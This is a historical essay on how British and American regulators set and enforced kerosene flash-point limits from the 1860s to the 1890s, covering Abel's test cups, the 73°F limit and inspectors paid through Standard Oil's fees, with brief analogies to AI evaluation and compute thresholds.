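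The chemists' cup agreed with Abel's later closed cup to within three degrees, so an oil that just passed at 100°F in the chemists' cup would have flashed between 97 and 103°F in Abel's. An oil that just passed at 100°F in the replacement cup flashed at about 73°F in Abel's. The importers had openly asked for the limit to be lowered by ten degrees, from 110 to 100°F. The change of cup effectively lowered it by roughly another 27 degrees, although the limit written in the bill was still 100°F.

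The Commons considered the bill in committee on 15 June. Some members wanted to postpone it or refer it to a select committee. Hansard reports that Thomas Horsfall, the member for the oil port of Liverpool, opposed both because he was satisfied that "the point of 100 which had been agreed on" would protect the public. The number itself did not change that week.

Ure's draft report for a select committee in the 1890s, reprinted in Truth, gives the fullest account of how the cup changed. According to Ure, the Petroleum Association asked the government to modify the chemists' test, and the government referred the request to Abel alone, telling him not to accept any change that would weaken it. Letheby and Attfield had more experience with flash points and were both in London, but nobody consulted them. When Attfield found out, he warned the government that the new test was much less strict,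 would cause disputes and would leave the public unprotected.

That is one member's charge, and Abel rejected part of it. Jesse Collings, the Home Office minister who answered the 1899 debate, said Abel absolutely denied having altered the chemists' test after conferring with the trade. Collings asked Ure whether he was suggesting that someone had "got at" Abel. Ure replied that he was not; he thought Abel had sincerely believed the second cup was better. Abel had told the select committee in 1896 that he had compared the two cups and found the second more reliable.

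Abel may have had a reasonable basis for this. Filling a cup to the brim and running the flame along a fixed wire leaves less to the tester's judgement than half-filling it and holding the flame "close" to the oil. Two testers using the full cup might well have agreed more often, but on a reading that was much too high.

Collings also argued that a scientist of Abel's standing could not have made an error of 27 degrees in 100. This argument is weak because two sound instruments can easily differ by that much. Kuchta and Burgess reported that hexanol flashed 38 degrees higher in a standard open cup than in a closed one.

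The Act became law in July 1868, and its rules on sale took effect the following February. Shops could still sell lamp oil that flashed below 100°F, but they had to label the bottle with a warning to take great care in bringing a light near it. The penalty for a missing label was £5. Inspectors of weights and measures gained the power to test oil.

### Why the open cup did not last

The Petroleum Act of 1871 replaced both earlier Acts but kept their flash-point limit and the open-cup test. Parliament made the Act temporary and renewed it every year until 1879.

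The Petroleum Association tested imported oil in London and issued certificates for it, while the Metropolitan Board of Works, the capital's main public authority, ran its own tests. The two bodies soon reached different conclusions, according to *Petroleum Association*, an industrial-history entry in Grace's Guide. New South Wales chose the Board's instrument for its *Storage and Sale of Kerosene Restriction Act of 1871*, which required testers to use it in a closed room free from draughts, presumably because moving air could carry off the vapour.

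In 1872 Parliament considered a bill to replace the test, and a House of Lords committee took a great deal of evidence on it, as Earl Beauchamp later recalled in Hansard. This weakens Ure's claim to the Commons that the government did not recognize the mistake until after July 1875, when it asked Abel to investigate the tests. Ministers may not have known the size of the error before then, but Parliament had heard in 1872 that the cup was in dispute.

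By the time Abel reported in August 1876, he considered the open test he had approved eight years earlier untrustworthy and "open to manipulation", in words Ure quoted. A tester could raise the reading just by heating the oil slowly.

His replacement was a closed cup, which later instructions and specifications describe. The tester pours in oil up to the tip of a small bent wire fixed inside the cup, then closes the lid. The cup sits in a warm water bath, which heats the oil gradually. A slide in the lid opens a hole and brings a small flame down to it, then closes again. The New Zealand Gazette's *Technical Instructions for Testing Flashing-Point of Oils* allowed exactly two seconds for the whole movement. The tester repeats this as the oil warms until he sees a flash.

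The wire fixes the oil level, and the slide fixes the movement of the flame. Even the critics in 1899 accepted Abel's cup as reliable. The cup can also test oil against different limits. Under the New Zealand instructions, the water bath starts at 130°F for oil that should flash near 73°F and at 160°F for oil that should flash near 100°F. Parliament could therefore have adopted the new cup with either limit.

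Rutland County Museum's *Flashpoint* describes a surviving Abel tester from the county's weights and measures department. The museum also credits Abel with inventing the open test of 1868, but Reckitt said the trade had prepared that test and Abel had accepted it.

### Majendie, Redwood and the choice of 73

After many experiments, Abel found that oils flashed on average about 27 degrees lower in the closed cup than in the open one. The old limit of 100°F therefore corresponded to about 73°F.

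Boverton Redwood helped with these experiments, according to Truth. He was secretary and chemist to the Petroleum Association from 1870 to 1889, so an employee of the importers helped measure the difference that determined which of their oil the law would control.

There is no sign that Redwood distorted the result. The critics used the 27-degree figure themselves, because their complaint depended on the open cup being wrong by that much. Redwood also knew more about testing petroleum than almost anyone else in Britain, which made him useful to Abel as well as to the importers. His influence on officials is a more serious concern, because they had to decide what to do with the figure.

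The main official was Colonel Vivian Majendie, the government's Chief Inspector of Explosives. According to the 1911 book, its author heard Majendie say that he had learned all he knew about petroleum from Redwood. In a memorandum dated 18 July 1878, Majendie advised the government to accept 73°F. His first reason, in the passage that Truth printed, was that the Petroleum Association, "the body really interested", would agree to it. The Scottish Mineral Oil Association wanted a higher limit, but Majendie thought the matter hardly concerned the Scots except as a way to hurt their competitors. He saw no use in continuing the discussion.

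Scottish refiners made their oil from shale, an oil-bearing rock, and kept its flash point at 100°F or more in Abel's cup, for safety, they said. They also stood to gain from a law that restricted American oil and left theirs alone, so Majendie had reason to suspect their motives. But the importers had just as strong an interest in 73°F, and he treated their agreement as a reason to adopt it. The printed passage describes a settlement between two trades and doesn't address how hot oil gets in a lamp or a shop. A hostile writer selected the passage, however, so Majendie may have considered safety elsewhere.

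The bill reached its committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 August 1879. In Hansard's short report, Lord Colchester warned against "undue laxity" and Beauchamp answered that the proposal resulted from experiments. Neither is reported as mentioning that the legal flash point would fall from 100 to 73 degrees.

The Act received royal assent ten days later and came into force at the end of the year. It also made the 1871 Act permanent. Putting every limit on Abel's scale shows when the standard changed:

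| Year | Legal number | Instrument | Approximate reading in Abel's cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862 Act | 100°F | None named | Anywhere from 73 to 100°F, depending on the tester's method |
| Bill of 8 June 1868 | 100°F | Three chemists' half-filled cup | 97 to 103°F |
| 1868 Act | 100°F | Open cup filled to the brim | 73°F |
| 1871 Act | 100°F | Same open cup | 73°F |
| 1879 Act | 73°F | Abel's closed cup | 73°F |

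The largest drop in the last column came in June 1868, although the legal flash point did not change. In 1879 the legal flash point fell by 27 degrees, but the standard stayed about the same.

Ure's account made this less clear. Collings asked him whether Parliament had lowered the flash point by 27 degrees in 1879, and Ure said that it undoubtedly had. Asked whether it had also done so in 1868, he replied, "Certainly not," and argued that a careful and honest tester could have got an accurate result from the open cup. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, which was that the cup itself was misleading. The critics would have had a stronger case if they had said that Parliament relaxed the standard in 1868 without realising it and confirmed the relaxation in 1879.

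### Why 73 was not stricter than 100

The petroleum Acts controlled oil that flashed below a set temperature, so with the same instrument, a lower limit exempted more oil. Readers can easily mistake the 1879 limit of 73°F for a tougher one than the 100°F of 1871, because lower limits are stricter in familiar cases such as speed limits. An online encyclopedia article, *Petroleum Act 1879*, calls the 73°F limit "a more stringent standard".

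Henry Kimber, who opposed the 1899 bill, told the Commons that Britain used 160 million gallons of petroleum a year. About 30 million flashed below 73°F in Abel's cup and 34 million above 100°F. The remaining 96 million or so, three-fifths of the total, were exempt from the Acts under the 73°F limit but would have been covered under a 100°F limit. They included the American export grade that flashed at 73°F.

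Some local officials still had the old limit in mind thirteen years after the change. In 1892 an MP complained that local authorities were warning grocers that they needed a licence to keep petroleum, even when they stocked only ordinary lamp oil. According to Hansard, Henry Matthews, the Home Secretary, replied that he had no information about such notices, but that they did not appear justified for oil outside the Acts. He explained that the 1871 Act had set the limit at 100°F and the 1879 Act had changed it to 73°F.

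The new law was probably a little stricter than the old one. The 27-degree difference between the limits matched the average gap between the two instruments' readings, but the gap was probably wider for kerosene with a little naphtha in it. Some of that oil could have passed at 100°F in the open cup and failed at 73°F in Abel's closed cup. Testers also had fewer ways to get a bad oil past the closed-cup test. These gains came from the better instrument and would have been just as large with a higher limit.

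### The same standard or the same mistake?

The Home Office argued that replacing the old flash point with its equivalent under the new test left the law unchanged. Collings told a deputation that there was "absolutely no difference" between the flash point of 1871 and the one then in force, only a different method of testing. Sir Edward Hill, a Bristol MP on the same side, said that Parliament had called the 1871 flash point "by its proper name". On this view, an oil that was free of restrictions before 1879 should stay free of them, since the oil itself had not changed. This view also held that anyone who wanted a stricter law should argue for one openly and show that the country needed it.

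Kimber added that the Parliament of 1879 had eight more years of experience than the Parliament of 1871, so there was no reason to prefer the earlier number. Collings dismissed the dispute over the chemists' cup as irrelevant. Even if someone had blundered in 1868, he said, the country had lived with the result for thirty years and could judge the oil by its record.

Other governments had also accepted limits close to Britain's 73°F. Germany adopted Abel's test soon after Britain did and set its limit about three degrees lower, and Collings said that Austria, Italy and most of Europe had followed. This is weaker evidence that the British limit was safe than that it was not unusual, because governments that copied the British test may also have started from the British number.

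The critics began from Letheby's reason for choosing 100°F, which was that he wanted a flash point above any temperature the oil would reach in a store or a lamp. Parliament had then written 100°F into three Acts in a row. When Abel showed that the open cup read 27 degrees too high, the critics thought the obvious remedy was to keep 100°F and measure it properly. Truth quoted the physicist Lord Kelvin, who told the select committee in 1896 that this "ought to have been" the logical outcome of Abel's work, and that he could not think how Abel had dropped to 73°F. It also quoted Attfield, the surviving critic among the three chemists, who called 73°F badly founded because people commonly burned the oil at higher temperatures.

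Ure compared Parliament to someone who gives the correct time to a man whose faulty watch makes him 27 minutes late for every appointment, then tells him to keep arriving 27 minutes late. In his summary, the first Act set the correct flash point but gave no means of finding it, the second set the correct flash point but gave a wrong means of finding it, and the third gave a correct means but set the wrong flash point.

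The critics' argument is weak where it claims to know what Parliament intended. In 1868 MPs voted for the flash-point limit and the test cup together, and the importers had agreed to 100°F on the understanding that their oil would pass. Nobody can show that the same MPs would have voted for 100°F in a closed cup, which would have restricted much of the American oil then on sale.

The two sides were also answering different questions. On 25 May 1894 the MP Alexander Cross pointed out that the shade temperature in London had reached 73°F on sixty days between April and September of the previous year, and asked whether the government had considered the danger. According to Hansard, H. H. Asquith, then Home Secretary, called the flash point "extremely disputable" and replied that 73°F had been chosen, after careful experiments, as the closed-cup equivalent of the old limit. Both statements were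 true, but Asquith had explained where the number came from without addressing whether oil became dangerous on a warm day.

The Home Office was right that the 1879 Act left roughly the same oil on sale, but the conversion could not show that this oil had ever been safe. Abel's experiments compared one cup's readings with another's, while Letheby's reason for the limit depended on the temperature of stores and lamps. Once officials knew that the old cup gave misleading readings, they had good reason to reconsider whether the oil was safe before making the law permanent.

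A regulator who improves a test of AI capabilities could face the same choice. Suppose a company must add safeguards when a model scores 50 per cent on a test of hacking ability. Testers then get better at elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, and the same model scores 70. Raising the threshold to 70 would treat existing models as before. But if the regulator chose 50 because a model with that much real ability could do serious harm, the better test shows that the old one missed some dangerous models, and the new threshold would still exempt them from the safeguards.

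### Testing oil in India

India's legislature adopted the British limit of 73°F in 1881. In 1882 an MP named Macfarlane asked whether the government meant to allow such a low limit, or the even lower one then under discussion, in a country at least 25 degrees warmer than Britain on average. According to Hansard, Lord Hartington, the Secretary of State for India, answered that the Indian legislature had settled the standard after full consideration and with his office's approval.

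The heat also caused trouble for testers. Abel wrote that oil exported from New York as 73-degree oil was flashing at 66°F in India, and he advised testers there to cool it to 56°F before they began. Burmese petroleum contained so much wax that it was thick or solid at about 60°F, and Abel warned that the ordinary procedure would give "entirely fallacious results" with such samples. They had to be liquid when the tester filled the cup, so his method was to cool the filled cup to the proper starting temperature in a refrigerator or cold water, wipe it dry, and then warm it in the usual way.

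*Truth* argued that it was absurd to chill a sample to find out whether it gave off explosive vapour at 73°F, when oil in an Indian tank might stand at 80 or 90°F.

The advice to cool the sample was sound as a way of measuring the flash point, though, because it let testers in New York and India measure the same property. A tester has to start below the flash point and work upwards. If he starts with oil at 85°F and it flashes at once, he learns only that the flash point is 85°F or lower. Warm oil may also fill the space under the lid with vapour before the test begins, which could account for some of the seven-degree difference between New York and India.

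The stronger objection was to the limit itself. Oil that flashes at 73°F gives off flammable vapour all day in a room at 85°F, however carefully it was tested. Defenders of the 73°F limit could at least say that many rooms in Britain were cooler than that for much of the year, but they could not say the same across much of India.

By 1899 India's legal flash point was 76°F in the closed cup, according to an answer to Sir Edward Hill in Hansard. But a cargo could still pass if its samples averaged at least 73°F and none flashed below 70°F. Four samples that flashed at 70, 72, 74 and 76°F would average exactly 73°F, so the cargo would pass even though only one of them met the legal figure. The allowance was a sensible way to handle uneven samples and small testing errors, but it meant that quoting India's limit as 76°F overstated it by three degrees for a whole cargo and by six for a single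 sample.

The Indian government had reviewed the limit and, in a dispatch of 24 April 1895, reported a few lamp accidents and saw no reason to raise the minimum. Officials in London cited the dispatch in defence of 73°F, although it covered only accidents that local officials had heard about and chosen to report. If those reports were reasonably complete, they suggest that oil could spend much of the year above its flash point without causing many accidents, because the vapour still needed a flame to reach it.

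## American oil inspectors, 1879 to the 1890s: who paid them and who held the stencil

In Iowa, Minnesota and Nebraska, nobody could legally sell lamp oil until a state inspector had tested it and stenciled his brand on the barrel. A grocer or householder had little else to judge the oil by. Fees on the oil paid for the inspections, and most of the oil belonged to the Standard Oil Company.

*First Biennial Report of the State Oil Inspector* (1885), by B. W. Blanchard, gives the Iowa inspectors' side. It reprints the law, lists the oil tested each month and answers Blanchard's critics. The accusations come mainly from the journalist Henry Demarest Lloyd, in *Wealth Against Commonwealth* (1894), a book-length attack on Standard Oil, and from an Omaha newspaper that campaigned against the company.

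### Iowa's law of 1884

Under the Iowa act of April 1884, the governor appointed a State Inspector for two years, with the Senate's consent. The inspector had to live in Iowa and have no interest in making or selling lamp oil. He chose his deputies, and he and they had to buy, at their own expense, the type of testing equipment that the State Board of Health selected. They were to reject any oil that gave off flammable vapour at 100°F in a closed cup holding at least half a pint.

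An inspector branded each barrel "Approved" or "Rejected for illuminating purposes" and added the flash point. Anyone who sold rejected or uninspected oil risked a fine of up to $300. A dealer who faked a brand, or refilled a branded barrel without a new inspection, could also go to jail for six months. A householder who knowingly burned unapproved oil risked a $10 fine.

The State Inspector had to post a $20,000 bond and each deputy a $5,000 bond, and people harmed by an inspector's misconduct could claim against these bonds. An inspector who knew of a violation and did not prosecute lost his job. But an inspector who falsely branded a barrel faced at most a $100 fine or thirty days in jail, plus damages. A dealer faced a much heavier criminal penalty for the same act.

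Blanchard and five deputies began work on 15 May 1884. They found that most of Iowa's oil arrived in railway tank cars at depots in the larger towns, where workers drew it off into barrels for the rest of the state. Standard Oil owned nearly all of these depots.

By the end of June 1885 the inspectors had tested nearly eight million gallons, in 1,086 tanks and more than 57,000 barrels. They had collected $8,798.55 in fees and spent $6,478.31, mostly on the deputies. Blanchard kept the remaining $2,320.24, or roughly $2,000 a year. He reported finding 249 barrels of illegal oil, which at fifty gallons a barrel was about one gallon in every 640 tested.

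### The hundred-and-first barrel

The owner of the oil paid the inspector directly, at a rate that fell as the lot grew. The lower rate applied to the whole lot, so at most of the points where the rate dropped, a lot just large enough to qualify cost less to inspect than a slightly smaller one.

| Barrels in the lot | Rate per barrel | Total fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 cents | $0.40 |
| 10 | 25 cents | $2.50 |
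| 11 | 15 cents | $1.65 |
| 20 | 15 cents | $3.00 |
| 21 | 10 cents | $2.10 |
| 100 | 10 cents | $10.00 |
| 101 | 5 cents | $5.05 |

A railway car held about a hundred barrels, and Blanchard complained that buyers often crowded in one more to get the five-cent rate. The extra barrel cut the inspector's fee from $10 to $5.05. At the lower rate, he needed a lot of 200 barrels to earn $10. Inspectors sometimes spent more to reach the oil than they earned by testing it.

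Blanchard asked the legislature to charge ten cents a barrel on all lots of 50 to 500 barrels, which would have removed the step in the fee at 101 barrels and raised his income.

The buyers had reduced the money available for checking the oil without making the oil any more dangerous. A rule about AI training compute could have a more serious version of the same problem. A developer whose planned training run was just above a legal threshold would have a reason to trim it to just below, with almost no change in what the model could do.

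### One test for many barrels

The Iowa act, read strictly, required a separate test of every barrel. Blanchard said each test took about half an hour, so a carload of 101 barrels would take five days and earn $5.05. He told the governor that he would need more than a hundred deputies to do this across the state.

That number looks too high, because at half an hour per barrel, the tests in his report would have taken eight or nine men fourteen months, working ten-hour days and losing no time on trains. Still, a man who tested twenty barrels a day at five or ten cents each would have collected only $1 or $2, before paying his fare. The legislature had required a test of every barrel but set the fees too low to pay for the work.

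Blanchard's deputies therefore took a little oil from each of several barrels, mixed it and tested the mixture. He argued that any poor oil in the lot would spoil the result. That depended on how many barrels they sampled for each mixture, and he did not give the number.

Suppose sound oil flashes at 110°F and one barrel contains 4 per cent naphtha. At the rate Shepherd and Perez measured for gasoline, that barrel would flash between 66 and 82°F. If the deputy mixed its oil equally with oil from one sound barrel, the sample would contain 2 per cent naphtha and flash in the high eighties or low nineties, and the deputy would catch the bad barrel. If the deputy mixed equal amounts from the bad barrel and nine sound ones, the flash point would be only three or four degrees below that of sound oil. The sample would pass easily, and all ten barrels would get the "Approved" brand.

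Blanchard also thought no refiner would bother to hide a few bad barrels in a carload, because the saving "would not amount to enough to buy a cigar". That is a fair answer to a charge of fraud, but barrels could also go bad by accident, and his own report describes how something similar might have happened to a can.

In June 1885 a lamp exploded in Mrs Kistler's jewellery store in Dubuque and smashed a show-case. The deputy, R. Morrill, heated oil from the can used to fill the lamp, and it ignited at 80°F. Mrs Kistler's son was supposed to have bought the oil from a store with a barrel that Morrill had branded 106°F. Morrill retested the barrel and it flashed at 106°F again, but the boy said he had gone to a nearer shop. The inspectors concluded that the can contained gasoline or benzine. One theory was that one of these had been left in the can and contaminated good kerosene. Residue in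 a reused barrel could have contaminated kerosene in the same way.

### The stencil

The act allowed an inspector to test oil in a tank, for a fee of $4, and brand the barrels that workers filled from it. He had to "see and know" that the oil going into the barrels was the oil he had tested. That was easy if the workers filled every barrel while he watched. But depots were often short of barrels, and dealers disliked filling many in advance because barrels lost oil in storage. A deputy who had tested a full tank might have had to wait days to see it emptied.

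Some deputies instead left their stencils at the depot and let the company's employees brand the remaining barrels. The State Board of Health forbade this. Blanchard called the rule "arbitrary", defended the practice where he thought it unavoidable, and asked the legislature to legalize it. He maintained that a deputy who had inspected everything that came into the building could still be certain about the oil, although the deputy was no longer there to see what came in.

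This admission makes a later accusation easier to believe. Lloyd writes that in 1890 an Iowa deputy complained formally to the governor that inspectors were leaving their stencils with companies in the Standard Oil group, which could then brand any oil as they liked. The deputy had refused to do this and would not brand a barrel until it was full. He said the group's representative had told him, "You are the only fool among the inspectors," and had promised that the group would stand behind him if lending his stencil got him into trouble.

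The governor asked for witness affidavits but did not investigate, and he refused to let anyone see the complaint. The deputy lost his post just before he was to take documents to a grand jury.

Blanchard's report supports one part of this story by showing that Iowa deputies had lent their stencils five years earlier. The deputy's claims that companies branded untested oil and that he lost his post for objecting remain allegations. Lloyd also says that the law obliged the governor to investigate a written complaint. The 1884 act told the governor to remove an unfaithful inspector but set out no procedure for complaints, so Lloyd may have had a later amendment in mind. Asking for sworn evidence was reasonable, but keeping the complaint secret is harder to defend.

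A few weeks later, the owner of a burned barn sued Iowa's State Inspector for failing to condemn the oil that had exploded in it. The courts had held the inspector liable by the time Lloyd wrote, so an inspector who let others use his name faced a real risk under his bond.

Lloyd quotes a Minnesota Senate committee that investigated the state's oil inspector in 1891. The committee found that he or his deputy had left stencils with several oil companies, whose employees branded the barrels with no state official supervising them. The full Senate adopted the report.

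In the same year, a reporter for the Omaha Daily Bee got into a Standard Oil group warehouse in Omaha without saying who he was. As Lloyd retells it, he watched workers fill barrels already marked "Approved. Flash Test 105°", load them onto railway cars and ship them with no inspector present. In Nebraska City he found several inspectors' stencils lying on the tanks, ready for use.

Lloyd promised to quote his sources word for word except for cuts, but he sometimes cut words that mattered. He quotes the Omaha Daily Bee as saying in December 1893 that Nebraska's law was "being still further annulled by the open defiance of the leading oil companies". The article, *One Good Law Gone Wrong*, blamed "negligence in its administration and open defiance by the leading oil companies". Lloyd left out the negligence of the state's own officials, which made the companies look solely responsible. His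 extracts from the Minnesota report may be accurate, but he may have cut them in the same way.

### Paid by the owner of the oil

An Iowa inspector earned the same fee for rejecting a barrel as for approving it, so the fee did not directly reward leniency. Blanchard assigned each deputy his own towns, so the owner could not pick a more agreeable inspector. That made a deputy more independent than an outside tester whom an AI company can choose as well as pay.

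The larger problem was that prosecuting dealers reduced Blanchard's own income, because he kept whatever money he did not spend. For each case he paid for a lawyer and for his travel, sometimes hundreds of miles, while the courts put the fines into the school fund. He asked the legislature to give half of each fine to whoever had reported the offence and to pay the costs of prosecution out of the rest.

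Minnesota tried to stop its inspector's pay from depending on the fees he collected. The legislature's *An Act to Fix the Salary of the Inspector of Illuminating Oils* (1889) gave him $2,400 a year, paid monthly as it was for other state officers. He still collected fees from the companies but had to hand them over to the state treasurer.

Yet the Senate committee found two years later that the oil companies had arranged to pay the inspector and his deputies. According to Lloyd, the inspector testified that he was under "no obligation to the State of Minnesota" and added, "The Standard Oil Company paid me." Lloyd does not say whether the arrangement began before or after the 1889 act. If it began after, the companies and the inspector undid the reform without changing the law.

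Between July and September 1891, the next inspector on record, H. B. Willis, inspected 15,260 barrels' worth of Standard's oil without the company's consent and then sued it for the fees. The Minnesota Supreme Court described the dispute in *Willis v. Standard Oil Co* (1892). The 1889 act required inspection in the railway tank car, before unloading, but Standard had already pumped some of the oil into storage tanks holding up to 2,000 barrels each. The company argued that the act set no fee for oil in a storage tank, so each tank should count as a single "package" under the older law, for which the fee was forty cents.

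The court replied that one might as well call a grain elevator a package. A company could not gain by moving oil that the law required it to leave in place, so Willis could follow the oil to the storage tank and charge the same fee as for the car. In 1893 the Minnesota Legislature replaced the system again. Its *Act to Govern the Inspection and Use and Sale of Illuminating Oils* required the governor, in much the same words as Iowa's act, to appoint an inspector with no interest in the oil trade.

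Nebraska's inspectors received salaries funded by fees. In December 1890, some farmers' delegates wanted to abolish the office of Smith Caldwell, the state's chief inspector, as a waste of public money. Caldwell told the Omaha Daily Bee that the office covered its own costs, paid a surplus into the treasury and cost the people "not one penny directly".

The office also depended on Standard for most of its fees. In February 1896 the Omaha Daily Bee printed figures from a later inspector, J. H. Edmisten, showing that Standard had paid about $9,117 of the year's $11,632 in fees, or nearly four-fifths. Much of this reflects Standard's share of the oil trade and is not evidence of favouritism. But if Standard had stopped shipping oil to Nebraska, the state could not have paid its inspectors from fees.

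Lloyd gives two other cases in which he thought an inspector had served the sellers. In 1888 Boston's fire marshal reported that kerosene had caused nearly a tenth of the city's fires the previous year. He collected oil from places where explosions had started fires and sent it to professors at the Institute of Technology in Boston and at Columbia's School of Mines, who found it below the state's standard. A state oil inspector examined similar samples and found them above it.

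The *Boston Herald* pointed out that the oil's owners paid the inspectors, and Lloyd plainly took this as the explanation. He may have been right, but he writes of "similar" samples rather than the same ones and does not give the readings. Two honest testers using different cups could easily have disagreed about an oil close to the limit.

The other case is from February 1879, when merchants from across Europe met in Bremen to complain about American oil. The American refiners sent a New York State oil inspector to speak for them. Lloyd took this from a report the American consul in Bremen sent to the State Department. The inspector blamed the poor oil on crude from the new Bradford field in Pennsylvania and on bad wicks. The merchants rejected both excuses.

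A public official was defending the firms whose oil his office existed to check, which was a plain conflict of interest. But the merchants mainly wanted oil free of acid and heavy oils, and stronger barrels with better glue. Naphtha was not their main complaint. Oil with the faults they described can still pass a flash test, so the case is weak evidence about whether New York's inspectors were letting dangerous oil through.

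### Certificates, tanks and unreported shipments

Iowa's inspectors relied on the refiners in another way. Blanchard wrote that the larger refineries owned the same type of cup as his deputies and tested oil before shipping it to Iowa. The local deputy usually received a certificate stating the flash point from the refinery's inspector before the oil arrived. He then ran his own test and nearly always got a matching result.

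This may show that the refiners tested carefully. Their tests would have kept some bad oil out of Iowa, at no cost to the state. But a deputy who already knew the expected result was not measuring independently. Someone who expects a flash at 106°F may take less care at 95°F, or attribute an early flicker to a draught. A deputy could have avoided this by testing the oil before he opened the certificate.

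Inspectors also could not test oil they did not know about. In small Iowa towns, several merchants would buy a carload together from an eastern dealer, divide it when it arrived and tell no one. Blanchard attributed this mostly to ignorance of the law.

Nebraska's inspections had a bigger gap, which a displaced chief inspector described in a November 1891 letter printed with the Omaha Daily Bee's *Not Up to the Mark*. The state allowed only five deputies, with two in Omaha, one in Lincoln, and two covering all the remaining towns. In those towns, the inspectors had to rely on "the honor" of the warehouse or depot manager to tell them when oil came in. If he didn't tell them, half of it or more could go out untested. The writer wanted each of these towns to have a deputy, whom the state would pay a share of the local fees.

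Storage tanks made a bad shipment harder to find. The Omaha Daily Bee said in its 1893 article that two or three carloads might flash several degrees above the legal limit and another 10 or 15 degrees below it, and that workers pumped them all into one large tank. In the paper's tests, the mixture sent to shops flashed 3 to 5 degrees below the limit. It often went into barrels that an inspector had branded after sampling one of the better cars.

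Minnesota's rule against unloading before inspection dealt with this problem. A carload of a hundred barrels would be only a twentieth of a full 2,000-barrel tank, so a deputy who tested the tank could miss a bad load that he would have caught in the car. But Standard had unloaded oil before Willis could test it, and he had to sue for his fees.

### Changing the test

Refiners could also avoid rejection if the legislature made the test easier. Lloyd accused the oil companies of lobbying for easier tests in Nebraska and, for years, in Michigan, which switched to the open cup in 1891. A few per cent of gasoline would have been enough to make an ordinary kerosene fail the new Michigan test, so the *Detroit Times* greatly exaggerated when it claimed that the test would allow a gallon of lamp oil made from one quart of kerosene and three of gasoline.

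Lloyd also wrote that, according to Michigan's Board of Health, fires and deaths in the state rose as the standard fell, but he gave no figures.

For Nebraska he relied on the Bee, which found in November 1891 that a recent amendment had lowered the standard and adopted a worse method of testing. If bad oil killed someone, the seller now faced a claim for damages instead of a manslaughter charge. The newspaper later called the law "the especial pet and creation" of Standard Oil, but offered no proof and said only that this was well known.

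No one disputed that the standard was low. Caldwell, the official in charge of the test, had said in 1890 that the state's standard was much lower than those of neighbouring states and that any change should raise it. He also complained that companies stamped their own, higher numbers on the barrels. He said that barrels marked "175 test" fell short of that figure nine times out of ten.

In late November 1891 the Bee published the results of its own tests. Its staff had bought oil in towns across the state, and Omaha families had sent in more. Three experienced testers worked from coded bottles, without knowing where the oil came from, and tested every sample at least twice. Only 3 of 27 samples reached 100°F in Elliott's closed cup, and one of the three came from Council Bluffs, just across the Missouri River in Iowa.

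But Nebraska law required 100°F in a different instrument, the Foster cup, which gave higher readings. One Omaha oil flashed at 87°F in Elliott's cup and 103°F in Foster's, so it was legal. The Bee tried 13 of its samples in the Foster cup, and 8 failed. Those eight are the strongest evidence of illegal oil, because most of the other failures in Elliott's cup show only that Nebraska's test was weak.

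The thermometers were also unreliable. The paper compared four with one that had a maker's certificate, and they differed from it by one to seven degrees. One that a state inspector had used read 100°F when the oil was several degrees cooler. An inspector using it could have followed every instruction and still approved illegal oil.

The Bee was campaigning, and the tests were its own, but it named the shops, described the method and included results that weakened its case. It also alleged that the companies had heard about the investigation and rushed in wagonloads of better oil from Council Bluffs. If so, even the oil that tested poorly may have been better than what Nebraskans usually burned.

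Edmisten gave the official view in 1896 that the Foster cup worked well enough for kerosene, and he reported no lamp explosions in Nebraska in the past year. But Omaha's fire department alone had recorded 17 alarms from exploding lamps in the first eleven months of 1891. Either the oil had improved a great deal or the two counts covered different things.

### Did the oil get better?

Blanchard's strongest evidence was that his deputies found only 249 barrels of illegal oil. The monthly tables in the Iowa State Oil Inspector's report show that they rejected 239 of these between 15 and 31 May 1884, the first two and a half weeks of inspection. They rejected the other 10 in March 1885 and none in the other twelve months.

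The fall in rejections does not show whether the law worked. Deputies may have condemned old stock in the first weeks, and refiners may then have sent better oil. Or the deputies may have started carefully and then come to rely on certificates, mixed samples and borrowed stencils.

Blanchard argued that cheating did not pay. A refiner whose oil failed inspection had to pay freight both ways and might lose the customer. Prices in the *Detroit Times* in 1891, about three cents a gallon for naphtha and nine for kerosene, largely support his argument for a single shipment. Replacing two gallons of kerosene with naphtha in a fifty-gallon barrel would have saved 12 cents, or $12 on a carload of a hundred barrels.

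A company that supplied most of the state had more to gain from adding naphtha. The same 4 per cent in all the oil that Blanchard's men inspected would have been worth about $19,000, more than twice what the whole system cost. Such a company also had less reason to fear losing customers where they had no other supplier. A witness whom Lloyd quotes on the poor oil of 1879 said that quality was not of "first-class importance" to the combination, because it had almost no competition. So Blanchard's argument holds only if the refiners expected his deputies to catch them.

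They probably did expect it, at least in Iowa. The Bee, which had every reason to find fault with Standard's oil anywhere, wrote in 1893 that approved oil had not caused a single true lamp explosion in Iowa since the law began nearly ten years earlier. That claim leaves out cases like Mrs Kistler's, where officials blamed gasoline, and nobody had counted carefully. But the single Council Bluffs sample supports it, as does the companies' alleged rush to fetch oil from there. Refiners seem to have made different oil for each side of the river to suit each state's test.

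Some of Iowa's bad oil may have crossed that river. The displaced Nebraska inspector called his state a "dumping ground" for oil that Iowa and other eastern states had rejected. Lloyd reports that the Bee gave instances in 1891 and two years later said it had a letter from the secretary of Iowa's Board of Health confirming the trade. Nebraska's inspector vigorously denied it, and nobody seems to have published a count of the barrels.

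If Nebraska was receiving Iowa's rejected oil, as charged, then someone in Iowa was still rejecting oil, which counts partly in favour of the state's inspectors. The threat of freight both ways may also have been weaker than Blanchard thought, because a dealer with condemned oil in Council Bluffs could sell it in Omaha instead of sending it back to Ohio or Pennsylvania.

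## Britain, 1890 to 1911: did the flash point predict lamp accidents?

London had 45 lamp accidents in 1873, 271 in 1890 and 473 in 1895, according to *Truth*. Critics of Britain's 73°F limit blamed the oil, while the Home Office and the American oil trade blamed cheap lamps and the people who knocked them over. The dispute continued through two official inquiries, a parliamentary bill and several inquests, but nobody seems to have collected the figures that could have settled it.

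### The 1890 inquiry and the safer lamp

In 1890 the Home Office asked Frederick Abel and Boverton Redwood to investigate lamp accidents. Redwood had left the importers' Petroleum Association only the year before. Their report also examined how different oils behaved, but the practical advice that came out of it was about lamps. *Truth* sneered, unfairly, that the two men found "it was all due to bad lamps".

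The London County Council based a public circular partly on their recommendations. *Petroleum*, an 1895 handbook signed "R. N. B.", describes the lamp that the council wanted people to buy. A thin metal tube surrounds the wick and reaches almost to the bottom of the reservoir, so the oil seals off the flame from the vapour in the reservoir. The reservoir is metal, and its only opening is for the burner. The lamp also has an extinguisher.

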